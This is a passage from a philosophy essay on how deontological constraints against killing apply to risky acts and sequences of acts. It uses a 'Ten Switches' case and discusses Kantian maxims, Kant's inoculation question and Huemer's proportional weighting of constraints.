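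The weak heart case still raises a serious difficulty for plan-level thresholds. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the power will fail after the third switch and end the series. The agent plans to pull the first two switches and, if the power stays on, five more. At the start, this plan has only a 4.88% chance of killing anyone, so it passes the threshold. But if the power stays on, the agent will pull seven switches, and the last five alone carry a 9.6% risk. The threshold permits this only because it was unlikely, and a bystander at the seventh switch could reasonably reject that as an excuse.

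### Norms for acts and norms for sequences

Bales and Benn (2020), in *Supererogation and sequence*, reject the principle that a sequence is problematic only if some act in it is. Their subject is supererogatory acts, which are good to do but not required. In their examples, Scrooge always does his duty but never does anything more. Sara gives birthday presents to 99 of her 100 colleagues. Kwame may give each of his twin daughters any amount of pocket money up to £10, and he gives one £10 and the other £1. Each act or omission seems permissible, but there is something wrong with the pattern.

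Bales and Benn consider two main explanations. Under the first, which they call the Act Approach, some of the acts are wrong because of their place in the sequence. Perhaps Scrooge has an imperfect duty to give, meaning that he must give at some point but can choose when. Each refusal raises the risk that he will die without having given anything. Once that risk passes some threshold, he must give at the next opportunity.

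According to the second explanation, the Sequential Approach, local norms apply to acts and global norms apply to sequences, and a sequence can break a global norm even if every act in it satisfies the local ones. Kwame's gifts are the best evidence for this. He could have avoided the unfairness by giving one daughter more or the other less, so it seems arbitrary to blame either gift. Bales and Benn only weakly prefer the Sequential Approach, and accept that people with different general views about morality may prefer the first explanation.

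The Act Approach doesn't apply easily to Ten Switches, even though it already uses a risk threshold. Scrooge's past refusals matter because his duty is still unfulfilled and he is running out of time. In Ten Switches, however, an agent's past pulls don't make the next one more dangerous if the risks are independent. Those pulls matter only if past risk counts in its own right, and Scrooge's case gives us no reason to think it does.

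Kwame's case doesn't settle the matter either. His gifts are unfair because they are unequal, which nobody could see by looking at one gift, whereas the ten pulls are supposed to be wrong because their risks add up to too much. Someone who accepts Minimalism can agree that Kwame has been unfair and still deny that the total risk matters. Bales and Benn also deliberately use "problematic" loosely, to cover both bad sequences and forbidden ones, so a sequence can be problematic in their sense without violating a constraint.

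Their approach shows that separate norms for acts and sequences needn't produce dilemmas. Supererogatory acts are optional, so there is always a sequence that satisfies both kinds of norm. Such a sequence also exists in Ten Switches, but not in Two Skiers if each shot is a duty.

Bales and Benn credit a reviewer with a further objection, which is more troubling here than in their own cases. If Scrooge knows he will have exactly ten chances to give and has refused nine times, surely he ought to give on the tenth. That makes the tenth refusal wrong, contrary to the Sequential Approach. Its defenders can reply that imperfect duties forbid certain sequences but never require particular acts. In Ten Switches, the same reply would mean that the agent must not make three pulls but, having made two, has no duty not to make the third. The global norm can't protect anyone unless it rules out that third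 pull. But if it does, the third pull is wrong, at least for this agent, and whether a pull is permissible again depends on the running total.

### When do acts belong together?

In the third chapter of *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach looks for a principle for when to judge acts separately and when to judge them together. In the example, a donor thinks saving one life matters more than curing any number of mild headaches. Lee-Stronach gives a life a value of 10 and lets the value of cured headaches rise towards 10 without reaching it. The donor has $1,000 and can choose between two charities. One reliably cures headaches, which is worth about 5. The other hands out mosquito nets that are nearly always defective, with a 1% chance of saving a life, which is worth 0.1. The donor therefore gives to the headache charity.

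Then the donor receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured still count, curing more adds only about 0.001, and the donor should take the chance of saving a life. If they don't count, curing headaches is again worth about 5, and the donor should cure more of them.

Always judging acts separately seems unacceptable, and so does always judging them together. If we judged them separately, a donation would be more valuable when the donor paid it in instalments, since each instalment would start again from zero. Judging them together would make the value of curing a headache today depend on every headache the donor had ever cured, or perhaps every headache anyone had ever cured.

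Lee-Stronach proposes that acts should be judged together when they settle claims that compete across time, so that helping some people now makes it impossible to help others later. For example, ambulances don't help people move furniture between emergencies. When different people have the competing claims, earlier acts aren't counted with later ones. But if the person with the most important claim stays the same, neglect of that person adds up even if the people with lesser claims, such as headaches, change. Lee-Stronach calls this only a sketch, and it concerns how to divide help rather than when to risk killing someone.

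It supports judging each pull in Ten Switches alone. Helping the people at the first switch doesn't prevent the agent from helping those at the second, and each pull puts a different bystander at risk. If every pull endangered the same bystander, the risks should be judged together, much as Aboodi, Borer and Enoch think they should be. The rescues would compete if the agent were permitted to pull only two switches and had to choose whom to save. But that limit holds only if the threshold applies to the whole series, so an objection based on it assumes what we were trying to find out.

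The account therefore gives a principled boundary, but not one that an absolutist who worries about killing *anyone* will like.

### Unplanned, unfinished and shared

Suppose the ten switches appear without warning over twenty years, and each time the agent reasonably believes it is the last. The agent never adopted a plan to pull ten, and never had a maximal option that included all ten pulls. A maximalist who ignores past risk will permit every pull, while one who counts it will forbid the third, even though the agent made no mistaken plan at the start. Judging the plan before its steps therefore helps little here. It helps more if the agent should have realised by the fifth switch that more were coming, because they could then have planned for the rest.

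Abandoned plans raise a different problem. Suppose an agent sets out to pull all ten switches but changes their mind after two. They have done exactly what someone who planned only two pulls would have done. Portmore can distinguish the two agents because he counts intentions as well as acts among an agent's options. Pulling the first switch is part of some permissible option, but pulling it while intending to pull all ten is not. The agent who intended to pull all ten was at fault for that intention, even though the two pulls were permissible.

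It can also be wrong to stop. Suppose an agent can save fifty people only by pulling two switches, each of which has a 2% chance of killing a bystander. If the agent pulls the first and then loses their nerve, they have endangered someone for nothing. If they had every reason to expect to finish, their mistake seems to be stopping, though an actualist would say that they shouldn't have started. At the second switch, they can save fifty people at a further risk of 2%, which is lower than the 3.96% they accepted at the start. So we can criticise them for stopping without saying that they had to make the first risk worthwhile.

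When several people share the steps, there may be no one who has the whole series as an option. Portmore discusses a case from the philosopher David Estlund in which a patient will die unless Dr. Slice operates and Dr. Patch stitches the wound. If only one of them acts, the patient will die a worse death. Neither doctor cares about the patient, and each goes golfing, knowing that the other will too. With the other away, neither doctor could have helped by going to the hospital, yet it is hard to believe that nobody did anything wrong.

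Portmore locates the fault in the doctors' attitudes. Each should have wanted the patient to live and intended to help if the other was willing. If both had had these attitudes, each would have had to go to the hospital. Portmore connects this with moral harmony, the idea that if everyone did what morality requires, the group would bring about the morally best result it could. No set of rules can satisfy a strict version of this idea. The philosopher Donald Regan showed that rules about acts alone fail in cases like this one, and that rules requiring anything more than acts fail if a mad telepath would cause a disaster whenever people complied. Portmore therefore asks only for the best result compatible with everyone responding properly to their reasons.

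This gives a better account of ten friends who take one switch each to get around the threshold. Each friend's pull carries a 2% risk, so a maximalist who looks only at acts has to permit it. But each friend also intends the group to carry out a plan with an 18.3% risk, and we can object to that intention. Ten strangers who don't know about each other have no such intention.

### Which step was wrong?

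If an agent has pulled all ten switches and only the series was wrong, it seems more accurate to say that the third pull was the last chance to avoid the wrong, without claiming that it was worse than the others. The third pull took the total over 5%, but it was no more dangerous than the first, and the agent could have stayed within the limit by leaving out any eight. Nor does it help to say that every pull was slightly wrong, because the first pull would then be wrong for an agent who went on but not for one who stopped, even if both had intended to stop.

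It is harder to decide whether the agent is to blame. Timmerman and Swenson discuss a plausible condition on which people are blameless for an act if it was permissible on their evidence and they did it for the right reasons and none of the wrong ones. An agent who pulls each switch to save lives seems to meet this condition for each of the ten acts. If we can blame people only for single acts, nobody is to blame for the series. But if a series can itself be an act, as Tenenbaum thinks, the condition doesn't excuse it, because the series was forbidden and the agent knew about all ten switches in advance.

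Timmerman and Swenson also show how people could escape blame too easily by foreseeing their own wrongdoing. Gabi has $500. Tomorrow she could use it to save three lives, but she knows that she would buy a tablet instead, and nothing she can do today would change that. So she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. Actualism implies that today's purchase is permissible, yet she seems just as blameworthy as if she had waited.

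Actualists who don't require present control can say that Gabi also ought to keep the money *and* save the three people, since that would be better than anything else she could do. She breaks this obligation by buying the tablet, even though she also ought to buy it today. This view is uncomfortable because it gives her two obligations that nobody could fulfil together. Actualists could instead trace the blame back to earlier choices, such as those that made Gabi so selfish.

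The earlier choice is easier to find for an agent who pulls all ten switches. They knew at the first switch that nine more were coming, and either planned to pull them all or failed to decide when to stop. We can blame them for that even if we can't say which pull was wrong. The agent who met the switches over twenty years, each time with good reason to think that switch was the last, made no such choice. If that agent has killed someone, they may feel terrible about it, but it is hard to see what they should have done differently unless they had a duty to keep count.

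## Does Kantian ethics judge the act or the policy behind it?

An agent who meets ten switches over twenty years, each time thinking it is the last, has no plan to pull ten. But they may still pull every one for the same reason, and in Kant's ethics we should assess that reason. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts. Tenenbaum writes its general form as a rule: whenever I am in circumstances C, I will use means M to pursue end E. Kantian duties forbid an act by forbidding the maxim behind it.

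This makes a maxim look like a policy. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant describes someone whose maxim is to increase their wealth by every safe means. This person holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. Keeping the deposit is a single act, but the maxim also covers the next deposit and any other safe way to get richer.

### The universal law test

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant asks whether we could will our maxim as a law that everyone follows. Some maxims could not even work as universal laws, which Kantians call a contradiction in conception. Kant's example is someone who needs money and borrows it on a promise they don't intend to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could get a loan by making one. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls this a practical contradiction, because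 the borrower depends on a method that would stop working if everyone used it for the same purpose.

Other maxims could work as universal laws, but a rational agent could not will them to be universal laws. This is a contradiction in the will. Kant's example is a well-off person who resolves never to help anybody. A world of such people could exist. But human beings have ends they can't reach alone, so anyone who willed that world would be giving up help they are bound to need.

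Killing is harder to fit into the test than lying, because killing still works when everyone does it. Korsgaard answers that someone who kills a rival to get a job also wants to keep the job, and couldn't count on living long enough to keep it if everyone killed for jobs. The philosopher Barbara Herman argues instead from what we can will. We have to be alive to pursue any end, so we can't will that other people treat our lives as disposable whenever killing us would be useful.

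### Ten steps with one maxim

Suppose someone plans to kill an uncle by giving him ten doses of poison, each harmless by itself. A Kantian can condemn the first dose without deciding how many acts there are, since every dose is a means to the uncle's death. The first dose is wrong even if the poisoner runs out after the second. The same goes for a killer who gets under the 5% threshold by splitting one near-certain killing into ninety shots, because the killer's maxim is still to kill.

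The agent in Ten Switches isn't trying to kill anyone. On Tenenbaum's account, we can directly will only what we know we can do by willing it, and someone who pulls a switch with a 2% chance of killing a bystander doesn't know that they will kill anyone. Their maxim is to endanger a bystander in order to save ten people. That maxim is the same at the tenth switch as at the first, so both pulls should get the same verdict, whatever it is.

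Risk can still matter because it is part of the circumstances in which the agent acts. In one of Tenenbaum's cases, a driver could save days of travel by taking a truck across farmland where children often play, but the truck is too high for the driver to see them. Doing this to sell wheat is clearly wrong. Tenenbaum assumes it would still be wrong during the school holidays, when more children are about, even to bring food to a town suffering from famine. But at harvest time a strictly enforced rule keeps children off the fields, and then the driver seems required to take the food across. We can compare these three maxims without multiplying the value of a child's life by anything.

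### A 2% risk as a universal law

The maxim "I will impose a 2% risk of death on a bystander whenever that saves ten people" seems to involve no contradiction in conception, since the switches don't depend on anyone's trust and would go on saving people however many of us pulled them. Korsgaard's argument about the job doesn't obviously rule it out either. The rescuer wants the ten to live, and if everyone adopted the maxim, those ten would sometimes be the bystanders. Someone put at this risk thirty-five times would have a slightly more than even chance of being killed. But each pull saves ten people for every one it endangers, so the average person would have been rescued about 350 times by then.

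Some deaths do become almost certain when everyone acts on the maxim. A million pulls would save ten million people and kill about 20,000. Could a rational agent will that?

A Kantian who wants to keep the constraint against killing one person to save others can't test for a contradiction in the will by asking what we would choose if we didn't know who we would be. If we could be any of the eleven people at a switch, our chance of death would be ten in eleven, or about 91%, if nobody pulled it. If somebody did, it would be a fiftieth of one in eleven, or about 0.18%, so anyone would choose the pull. But even if the pull were certain to kill the bystander, our chance of death would be only about 9%, so by the same reasoning we would have to will a law of killing one person to save ten. The surgeon in Transplant could use the same argument.

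Herman's argument keeps the constraint, but she designed it for maxims of killing. To extend it to the 2% maxim, we might say that anyone who wills a law that is almost certain to kill some people treats their lives as disposable. But this reasoning also rules out driving. Lazar remarks that many of us drive lethal machines past other people for something as trivial as buying chocolate. If fifty million people made one trip a day, each with a one in a million chance of killing someone, about fifty people would die every day.

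I think it is a mistake to look at the total number of deaths here, because that depends on how many people there are to follow the universal law. If the total mattered, a maxim of driving to the shops could be permissible on a small island and forbidden in a large country, even though each driver in both places took the same risk for the same reason. Kant's test is supposed to reveal something wrong with what the agent wills, and the size of the population isn't part of what the agent wills.

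Tenenbaum suggests that we can respect people without guaranteeing their safety. Even if lying to someone expresses disrespect, a small chance of misleading them need not express a little disrespect. Seriously endangering a person may be incompatible with respect, while driving carefully past them is compatible with it. This would separate the two maxims, since a 2% chance of death looks like serious danger and a one-in-a-million chance does not. But we drew that distinction by judgement, not by applying the universal law test.

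In some cases, adding up everyone's risks does produce a contradiction. *Imprudence and Immorality*, an article on financial risk, considers firms whose investments endanger the financial system. Such a firm depends on the system's stability, and so on other firms' not taking similar risks. It exempts itself from a rule it regards as binding on everyone, much like the borrower who makes a false promise. The article concludes that Kantian reasoning seems to demand more risk aversion than prudence does, and that prudence seems to demand more than expected value does. The argument doesn't carry over to Ten Switches, because nobody who pulls a switch relies on other people to leave theirs alone.

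### Whose description of the maxim?

All this assumes that we know the agent's maxim. An agent at the third switch might offer the maxim "I will pull the third switch on this panel at ten past three to save these ten people." Everyone could act on that maxim without trouble, since the occasion for it will never come again. The borrower could likewise limit his maxim to making false promises on a Tuesday to a lender with red hair. At the other extreme, the maxim "I will save as many people as I can" leaves out the bystander.

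Anscombe raised this objection in the 1958 article *Modern Moral Philosophy*, where she called Kant's rule useless unless we first stipulate which descriptions of an action are relevant to its maxim. Otherwise, we could get any verdict we wanted by changing how we describe the maxim. The objection is closely related to the problem of counting acts.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill replied that the maxim is the principle on which the agent actually acts, so we have to use the description that guides the agent rather than choose our own. In later work, O'Neill gave the example of making a visitor welcome by offering coffee. The host intends many details, such as which mug to use and whether to add milk, but could change any of them and still act on the same maxim. So we can ask the agent at the third switch whether they would still have pulled it at twenty past three, or if it had been the fifth.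 If they would, neither the time nor the switch's place in the sequence belongs in the maxim.

This is a good answer to someone who makes up a narrow maxim as an excuse. It is less useful against someone who really does have a peculiar maxim, and even honest people can be wrong about their own motives, as Kant stressed. But it does help with the agent who pulls all ten switches while always meaning to stop after the next one. Their maxim is apparently "At any switch, I will pull this one and the next, and then stop." Nobody can follow that at every switch, because acting on it each time means never stopping, so we don't need to imagine everyone else adopting it. Like the borrower's false promise, the agent's resolution to stop makes the present act look acceptable, but only as long as nobody asks what happens when they make it every time.

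An agent could avoid the inconsistency by adopting the maxim "I will pull two switches in any series, and no more" or the maxim "I will pull every switch that saves ten people at a 2% risk." Both are coherent, and the universal law test gives no reason to prefer the more cautious one. Each maxim covers all the agent's pulls, but the test does not involve adding up their risks.

Some series of acts have no single maxim. Suppose over the twenty years the agent pulls one switch out of pity, another to impress a friend, and a third because it is their job. Each maxim might pass, and there is no maxim of pulling ten switches to test. It seems odd that this agent should escape criticism that would apply to someone who did the same things from a single motive, even though the bystanders were in just as much danger. Tenenbaum's view that adopting a general policy is itself an act doesn't help, because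 this agent never adopted one.

A Kantian could look for a maxim that underlies the agent's others, such as not caring how much danger one causes. Never having thought about the total danger isn't enough to show that someone has this maxim, but deliberately avoiding the question might be. Tenenbaum discusses a host who would rather cook meat and avoids phoning a guest for fear of learning that the guest is vegetarian. The host has a duty to serve a vegetarian meal if the guest is vegetarian, whether or not the host knows, so the host has to find out. Similarly, an agent in Ten Switches can't comply with a duty not to kill by covering the warning light. If looking takes no effort, the duty requires them to look. This approach deals with the incentive to stay ignorant more directly than a risk threshold can, although it leaves open what to do when nobody can find out.

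### Could the bystander share the agent's end?

Kant's humanity formula requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He says a false promise to repay a loan is wrong because the lender could not possibly agree to be treated this way, and so could not share the borrower's end. O'Neill and Korsgaard develop this idea, and on their readings deception and coercion are wrong because they leave the other person no real opportunity to refuse.

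The agent in Ten Switches doesn't use the bystanders as means, since the rescues would work just as well if the bystanders were somewhere else. But in Kowalczyk's suitcase cases, pushing works only because somebody's body stops the trolley. The ban on using people isn't enough by itself, because it would allow the agent to pull a switch with a 90% chance of killing someone. We also have to ask what it involves to treat the bystander as an end.

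One suggestion is that we may expose people to a risk only if they can share our end in doing so. This works well for Smith's case of the revolver that is almost certainly empty, since a sleeping neighbour could hardly share the end of someone who fires it at them for fun. Neighbours can share the end of making toast, since they want breakfast too, and nearly anyone could share the end of saving ten lives.

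However, it can't be enough that the victim could share the end. The healthy patient in Transplant may want the other five to live, but the surgeon takes away the patient's chance to say no. A bystander who has never heard of the switches doesn't have that chance either. If this is what wrongs people, then any risk imposed without asking wrongs them. Drivers can't ask every pedestrian, so we seem to be back to the any-risk rule.

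Perhaps it is enough that people could have refused, or could have helped to set the terms. Pedestrians know that there are cars, use the roads themselves, and can campaign for a lower speed limit. None of this is true of someone who happens to be standing near a stranger's panel of switches. On this view, a warning bell that gave the bystander time to walk away would do more to justify pulling a switch than cutting the risk from 2% to 1%. That seems right to me, though it doesn't tell us what to do when there is no bell and ten people are about to die.

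Under the humanity formula, we consider each person separately, so we add up risks in much the same way as under Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's proposal. A bystander endangered by every pull might accept the first but reasonably object by the sixth that they were bearing too much risk for other people's emergencies. Tenenbaum's complaint about the individualist proposal then applies here too. When a risk comes about, the agent has foreseeably killed a particular person, and the fact that nobody in particular was in much danger beforehand does little to justify that death.

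### Kant's question about smallpox

Kant came closest to discussing risks of this size in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. The book includes "casuistical questions", which Ramsauer (2026), in *Kant's Casuistical Questions*, describes as eight small sections added to the discussions of specific duties. One set follows the duty not to commit suicide. Kant had already used suicide in the *Groundwork* as an example of an act that fails both the universal law test and the humanity formula, as Ethics of Suicide's *Immanuel Kant* explains. In the casuistical questions he turned to harder cases, asking whether it was suicide when the legendary Roman Curtius threw himself into a chasm to save his country, and whether someone may have themselves inoculated against smallpox.

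Inoculation meant infecting a healthy person with pus from a sick one, in the hope that a mild case would protect them from a worse one later. Some people died of it. In the passage Schulting (2025) quotes, Kant says people who undergo inoculation put their lives in danger even though they do it to preserve their lives. He thinks their position is much more doubtful than a sailor's, because a sailor at least doesn't cause the storm. He then asks whether inoculation is permitted, but doesn't answer.

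Kant doesn't mention how likely the sailor or the inoculated person is to die. A long voyage might have been more dangerous, but the sailor only enters a danger they didn't create, while the inoculated person causes their own disease. If that difference is what matters, the agent in Ten Switches is in a worse position still, because they create a danger to someone else. Kant also hesitated over inoculation even though the person at risk consents and shares the end completely. Anyone who thinks the humanity formula is only about consent has to explain why he found this case difficult.

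A doctor in charge of inoculations wrote to Kant in 1799, and again in 1800, to ask for an answer. Kant drafted a reply but never finished it. The published question doesn't bring out the difference between a patient, who takes the risk once, and a doctor, who imposes it repeatedly. Suppose that inoculation kills 2% of patients, while smallpox would eventually kill 10% of the people who went without. After fifty patients, the chance that the doctor had killed at least one would be about 64%. An absolutist doctor who applied a 5% threshold to the cumulative risk of killing someone would have had to stop after two patients.

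The Kantian way of judging a series seems better here. The doctor acts on the same maxim with the fiftieth patient as with the first, which is to expose people, with their agreement, to a small danger to protect them from a greater one. If that was acceptable once, it is hard to see why the fiftieth patient should go without protection because of the other forty-nine. But unlike the bystanders in Ten Switches, each patient stands to gain from their own risk.

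Kant may not have meant the question to have an answer. Ramsauer compares the casuistical questions to a therapist's work, in which understanding the source of a difficulty is the first part of dealing with it. On that reading, Kant makes the comparison with the sailor to show why inoculation might trouble someone who takes the duty of self-preservation seriously.

### Dignity, price and insignificant risks

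Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017), in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, start from another distinction in the *Groundwork*, between things, which have a price and can be replaced by something else of equal value, and persons, who have a dignity that puts them above any price. When outcomes are certain, it follows that we may never sacrifice a person for the sake of things. They ask how anyone can follow this rule when almost every way of getting things puts somebody at risk.

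Smith's arithmetic for a similar ranking, in which saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches, shows what goes wrong. We score each outcome with a pair of numbers, the first for deaths and the second for headaches, so one death scores (−1, 0) and one headache scores (0, −1). To compare two acts, we average the scores of each act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and compare the first numbers. We compare the second numbers only if the first are equal.

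Scoring options with these pairs is better than giving a death infinite disvalue. Suppose a doctor has three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease, with a 20%, a 1% and a one in a hundred million chance of killing the patient. If a death were infinitely bad, all three drugs would be infinitely bad and the doctor could use any of them. With the pairs, the third drug correctly comes out best. But suppose driving to the pharmacy for a friend's headache has a one in ten million chance of killing someone. The drive scores (−0.0000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so we must stay at home, even if the drive would cure a million headaches. If dignity comes first in the pair and price second, material goods count only when the risks to people are exactly equal, which they practically never are.

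Bjorndahl and colleagues respond with a notion of *morally insignificant risk*, on which some risks to dignity are small enough that an agent may take them for a material benefit. The framework is meant to allow this without giving up the core Kantian commitments. They claim that valuing persons above all price is compatible with sometimes driving to the pharmacy. Barrington groups the proposal with others on which agents ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities.

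*Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, which Lazar calls intentionally very limited in scope, does not cover Ten Switches. It is about persons and things, and sets aside tragic cases in which respect for one person conflicts with respect for another. Ten Switches involves people on both sides of every switch. To fit the case into the model, we would have to replace the rescues with something like money and reduce the risk until it looked insignificant.

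The problem of sequences would remain. If any two insignificant risks are insignificant together, then so are a million, and an agent may take risks for money until it is practically certain that someone will die. If some two insignificant risks are significant together, Jackson and Smith's conflict returns. So the Kantian ranking's consistency in a single decision doesn't guarantee consistency over many.

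New information can force us to consider a risk we had been ignoring. Smith imagines an act with three possible outcomes, whose probabilities are 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%. If we ignore anything below 0.1%, we ignore the third. But if we then learn that the first outcome won't happen, the probability of the third rises to 1%, and we can no longer ignore it. Similarly, a driver may reasonably disregard the chance of an accident when setting off, but has to consider it once the brakes feel soft. In Kantian terms, the circumstances have changed, so carrying on would be acting on a different maxim.

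A Kantian also has to decide whether the risk that must be insignificant is that of each act or of everything the maxim covers. Suppose that a risk counts as insignificant below one in 100,000, and that each drive to work has a one in ten million chance of killing someone. Each drive is well below the limit, but the commuter's maxim is to drive to work, which covers perhaps 20,000 trips over forty years. Their total risk is about 0.2%, two hundred times the limit, so judging everything the maxim covers would forbid commuting by car. We can get the sensible answer about commuting by judging each trip separately, but then we have gone back to act-by-act evaluation.

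## Should constraints be weighed against benefits so that acts and plans agree?

If a risk counts for nothing below some limit, the verdict on a commuter depends on whether we look at one drive or at forty years of driving. Huemer proposes dropping the limit and letting every risk count in proportion to its size. If an agent has a reason of weight *W* against an act that is certain to break a constraint, then the agent has a reason of weight *p* × *W* against an act that has probability *p* of breaking it. We measure *W* by the amount of some ordinary good needed to outweigh the violation. If *W* is 200 lives, a 1% chance of killing an innocent person counts against an act as heavily as failing to save two people.

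### Why the steps and the plan agree

In a series of *n* acts, the first saves *B*₁ people at a risk *p*₁ of killing someone, the second saves *B*₂ at a risk *p*₂, and so on. We assume that benefits are additive, so saving ten people and then ten more is worth the same as saving twenty at once. We also assume that the acts are independent, meaning each has the same risk and benefit whatever the agent does about the others.

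An act passes if its benefit is at least as great as the weight of its risk, so the first passes if *B*₁ ≥ *p*₁*W*. If every act passes, we can add up the inequalities:

*B*₁ + *B*₂ + ... + *B*ₙ ≥ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + ... + *p*ₙ) × *W*

The left side is the plan's total benefit. The probabilities on the right add up to the expected number of killings, so if each killing weighs *W*, the right side is the total weight against the plan. The plan therefore passes too.

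An absolutist might care only about whether the plan kills *anyone*, and so count *W* once however many people die. The plan still passes, because the chance of at least one killing is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But it is better to count every killing, because counting *W* only once violates Huemer's companion principle, Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right. Suppose *W* is 1,000 and each of ten switches saves nineteen people at a 2% risk. Each pull fails, since its risk weighs 20. All ten save 190 people at an 18.3% risk, which weighs only 183, so ten wrong pulls would make a permissible plan.

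In Ten Switches, the weights come out as follows, measured in lives:

| Switches pulled | People saved | Weight of the risk if *W* is 200 | Weight of the risk if *W* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any switch that saves ten | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Fourth or seventh | 50 | 4 | 20 |
| Fourth and seventh | 100 | 8 | 40 |
| First, fourth and seventh | 110 | 12 | 60 |
| All ten | 180 | 40 | 200 |

If *W* is 200, every pull passes, and so does the plan to make all ten. If *W* is 1,000, only the fourth and seventh pulls pass. A plan to make just those two also passes, but the plan to make all ten fails.

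The fourth row shows that the proof doesn't work in reverse. If *W* is 1,000, pulling the first, fourth and seventh switches passes as a plan, although the first pull fails by itself, because the surplus from the two large rescues covers the loss on the small one. An agent can avoid this by choosing the plan with the largest surplus. Since a plan's surplus is the sum of its steps' surpluses, that plan contains exactly the switches worth pulling on their own.

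On this view, the agent doesn't need a running total of past risks, because they add the same amount to every remaining option. Pulling a master switch counts exactly as much as ten separate pulls, so it doesn't matter how we count acts. Huemer's proposal keeps reduction, separability and dynamic consistency, and gives up only the risk threshold.

It also gives the agent a reason to look at the warning light on the fourth switch. If *W* is 1,000, pulling without looking saves fifty people at a risk that weighs 20, for a surplus of 30. Looking first and pulling only on green saves an average of 45 people at no risk. If *W* is 200, the agent should pull even on red, so looking makes no difference. The agent gains nothing by covering the light in either case.

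### What a finite weight permits

The drawback is that enough good can justify an act that is certain to violate a constraint. If *W* is 200, an agent may kill an innocent person to save 201 others. The surgeon in Transplant must still spare the healthy patient, but only because too few people are waiting for organs.

Huemer accepts this, but points out that justice and individual rights can still give way only in extreme circumstances. He can't see what evidence supports absolutism over a moderate view that avoids the problem of risk. Many philosophers would count this consequence as an advantage. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) describes the failure to prevent catastrophes as perhaps the most common and forceful criticism of absolutism. Anyone persuaded by Tarsney's Anti-Absolutist Sorites already agrees that an agent may kill ten people to save 10,000, which is what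 a weight of 1,000 allows.

Any exact value of *W* looks as arbitrary as an exact risk threshold. The agent may pull the eight smaller switches if *W* is 499 but not if it is 501. But the arbitrariness matters less for *W*, because a small change in *W* alters the verdict only when the benefit and the risk are almost equally weighty. Under a 5% threshold, by contrast, a tiny increase in risk can rule out saving a million people.

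Everyday risks cause more trouble. Suppose a drive to the shops has a one in a million chance of killing someone who would otherwise have lived another forty years. If *W* is 200, that risk weighs as much as losing about three days of life, and if *W* is 1,000, about fifteen days. Few trips to the shops are worth that much to anyone. If an hour's worth of benefit is enough to justify the trip, *W* can't be much more than 3, and an agent could then kill one person to save three. (With a risk of one in ten million, *W* could be almost 30.)

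A moderate could give accidental killings a lower weight than intentional ones. But the deaths in Ten Switches are also unintended, so a weight low enough to permit driving would hardly restrain the agent there. Alternatively, a moderate could say that no number of small conveniences adds up to the value of a life. That is plausible, but it means dropping the assumption that benefits are additive, which the proof depends on.

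### Moderates who keep a threshold

Not every moderate accepts Huemer's arithmetic. Jackson and Smith's *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016) extends their attack on absolutism to deontology in general. As Lee-Stronach reports, their targets now include moderates who think a large enough good can justify murder or lying in extreme cases.

This kind of difficulty can arise in Ten Switches. A moderate might keep the 5% threshold but let an agent exceed it to save at least 200 people. Each pull is then permissible on its own, but pulling all ten is wrong because it carries an 18.3% risk and saves only 180. If we add an eleventh switch that saves twenty people at a 2% risk, pulling all eleven saves exactly 200 and is therefore permissible, even though the risk rises to 19.9%. The agent may pull up to two switches or all eleven, but not any number from three to ten.

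The conflict can arise without a sharp threshold. Suppose the number of people an act must save is 10,000 × *p*², so that doubling the risk quadruples the required benefit. A single pull must then save four people, which it does. Pulling all ten must save about 335 people but saves only 180. Whenever the required benefit rises faster than the risk, small risks can each be justified separately but not as a whole. A risk threshold is an extreme case, in which the required benefit suddenly becomes infinite.

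So a moderate who wants steps and plans to agree can't treat large risks as disproportionately worse than small ones. This is a drawback, because many deontologists, including Tenenbaum, want to treat them that way.

### Which forms of absolutism survive?

An absolutist won't want to put a price on killing at all. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach asks which absolutist theories can still deal adequately with risk. He requires a theory to meet five conditions:

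- **Action Guidance.** It gives every morally relevant act a verdict, either permissible or impermissible.
- **Permissible Risk.** It permits some acts that might break a constraint.
- **Impermissible Risk.** It absolutely forbids some acts that are not certain to break one.
- **Moral Equivalence.** It gives morally equivalent acts the same verdict in morally equivalent situations.
- **Moral Dominance.** If two acts are equally good and one is less wrongful, it permits only the less wrongful one in a forced choice between them.

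Option absolutism forbids an act because of its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, whatever the alternatives are. Lee-Stronach proves that such a theory must draw a line on its scale of risk, however it measures risk. Enough permissible acts will then add up to something equivalent to a forbidden act, which violates Moral Equivalence. The proof assumes that a plan has no moral properties beyond those of its acts. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that one could reject this assumption, as Tenenbaum does.

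Option absolutism also violates Moral Dominance. Suppose an agent must pull one of two levers, which save the same people at risks of 10% and 20%. A fixed 5% threshold forbids both. There is plainly some reason to prefer the safer lever, but the theory can't take it into account.

Relational absolutism avoids this by comparing each act with its alternatives. For instance, it might require the agent to maximise expected moral value. But if each consideration adds the same value whatever accompanies it, enough good will outweigh any wrong, and the constraint disappears. This is Huemer's proposal again, which Lee-Stronach compares to a Faustian bargain.

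Lee-Stronach's solution is what he calls property absolutism, which gives some considerations, such as respect for persons, priority over others. One version ranks acts first by expected wrongness and uses their benefits only to break ties. This lexicographic rule meets all five conditions and makes steps and plans agree in Ten Switches, but it does so by requiring the agent to leave every switch alone, since that involves no risk of killing anyone. It meets Permissible Risk only because an agent sometimes has no safe option and may then take the least bad one. When there is a safe option, it works like the any-risk rule.

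The other version puts an upper limit on how much good can count. Lee-Stronach justifies both versions by arguing that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. He finds this idea in Kant, who held that everything else has worth only if it is accompanied by a good will. Someone who tortures a child to make a whole society happy, for example, can't claim full moral credit for the happiness.

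### Benefits with an upper limit

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate the view that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. To see how an upper limit would work in Ten Switches, let each killing weigh 100 and let the value of saving *n* people be:

20*n* / (*n* + 60)

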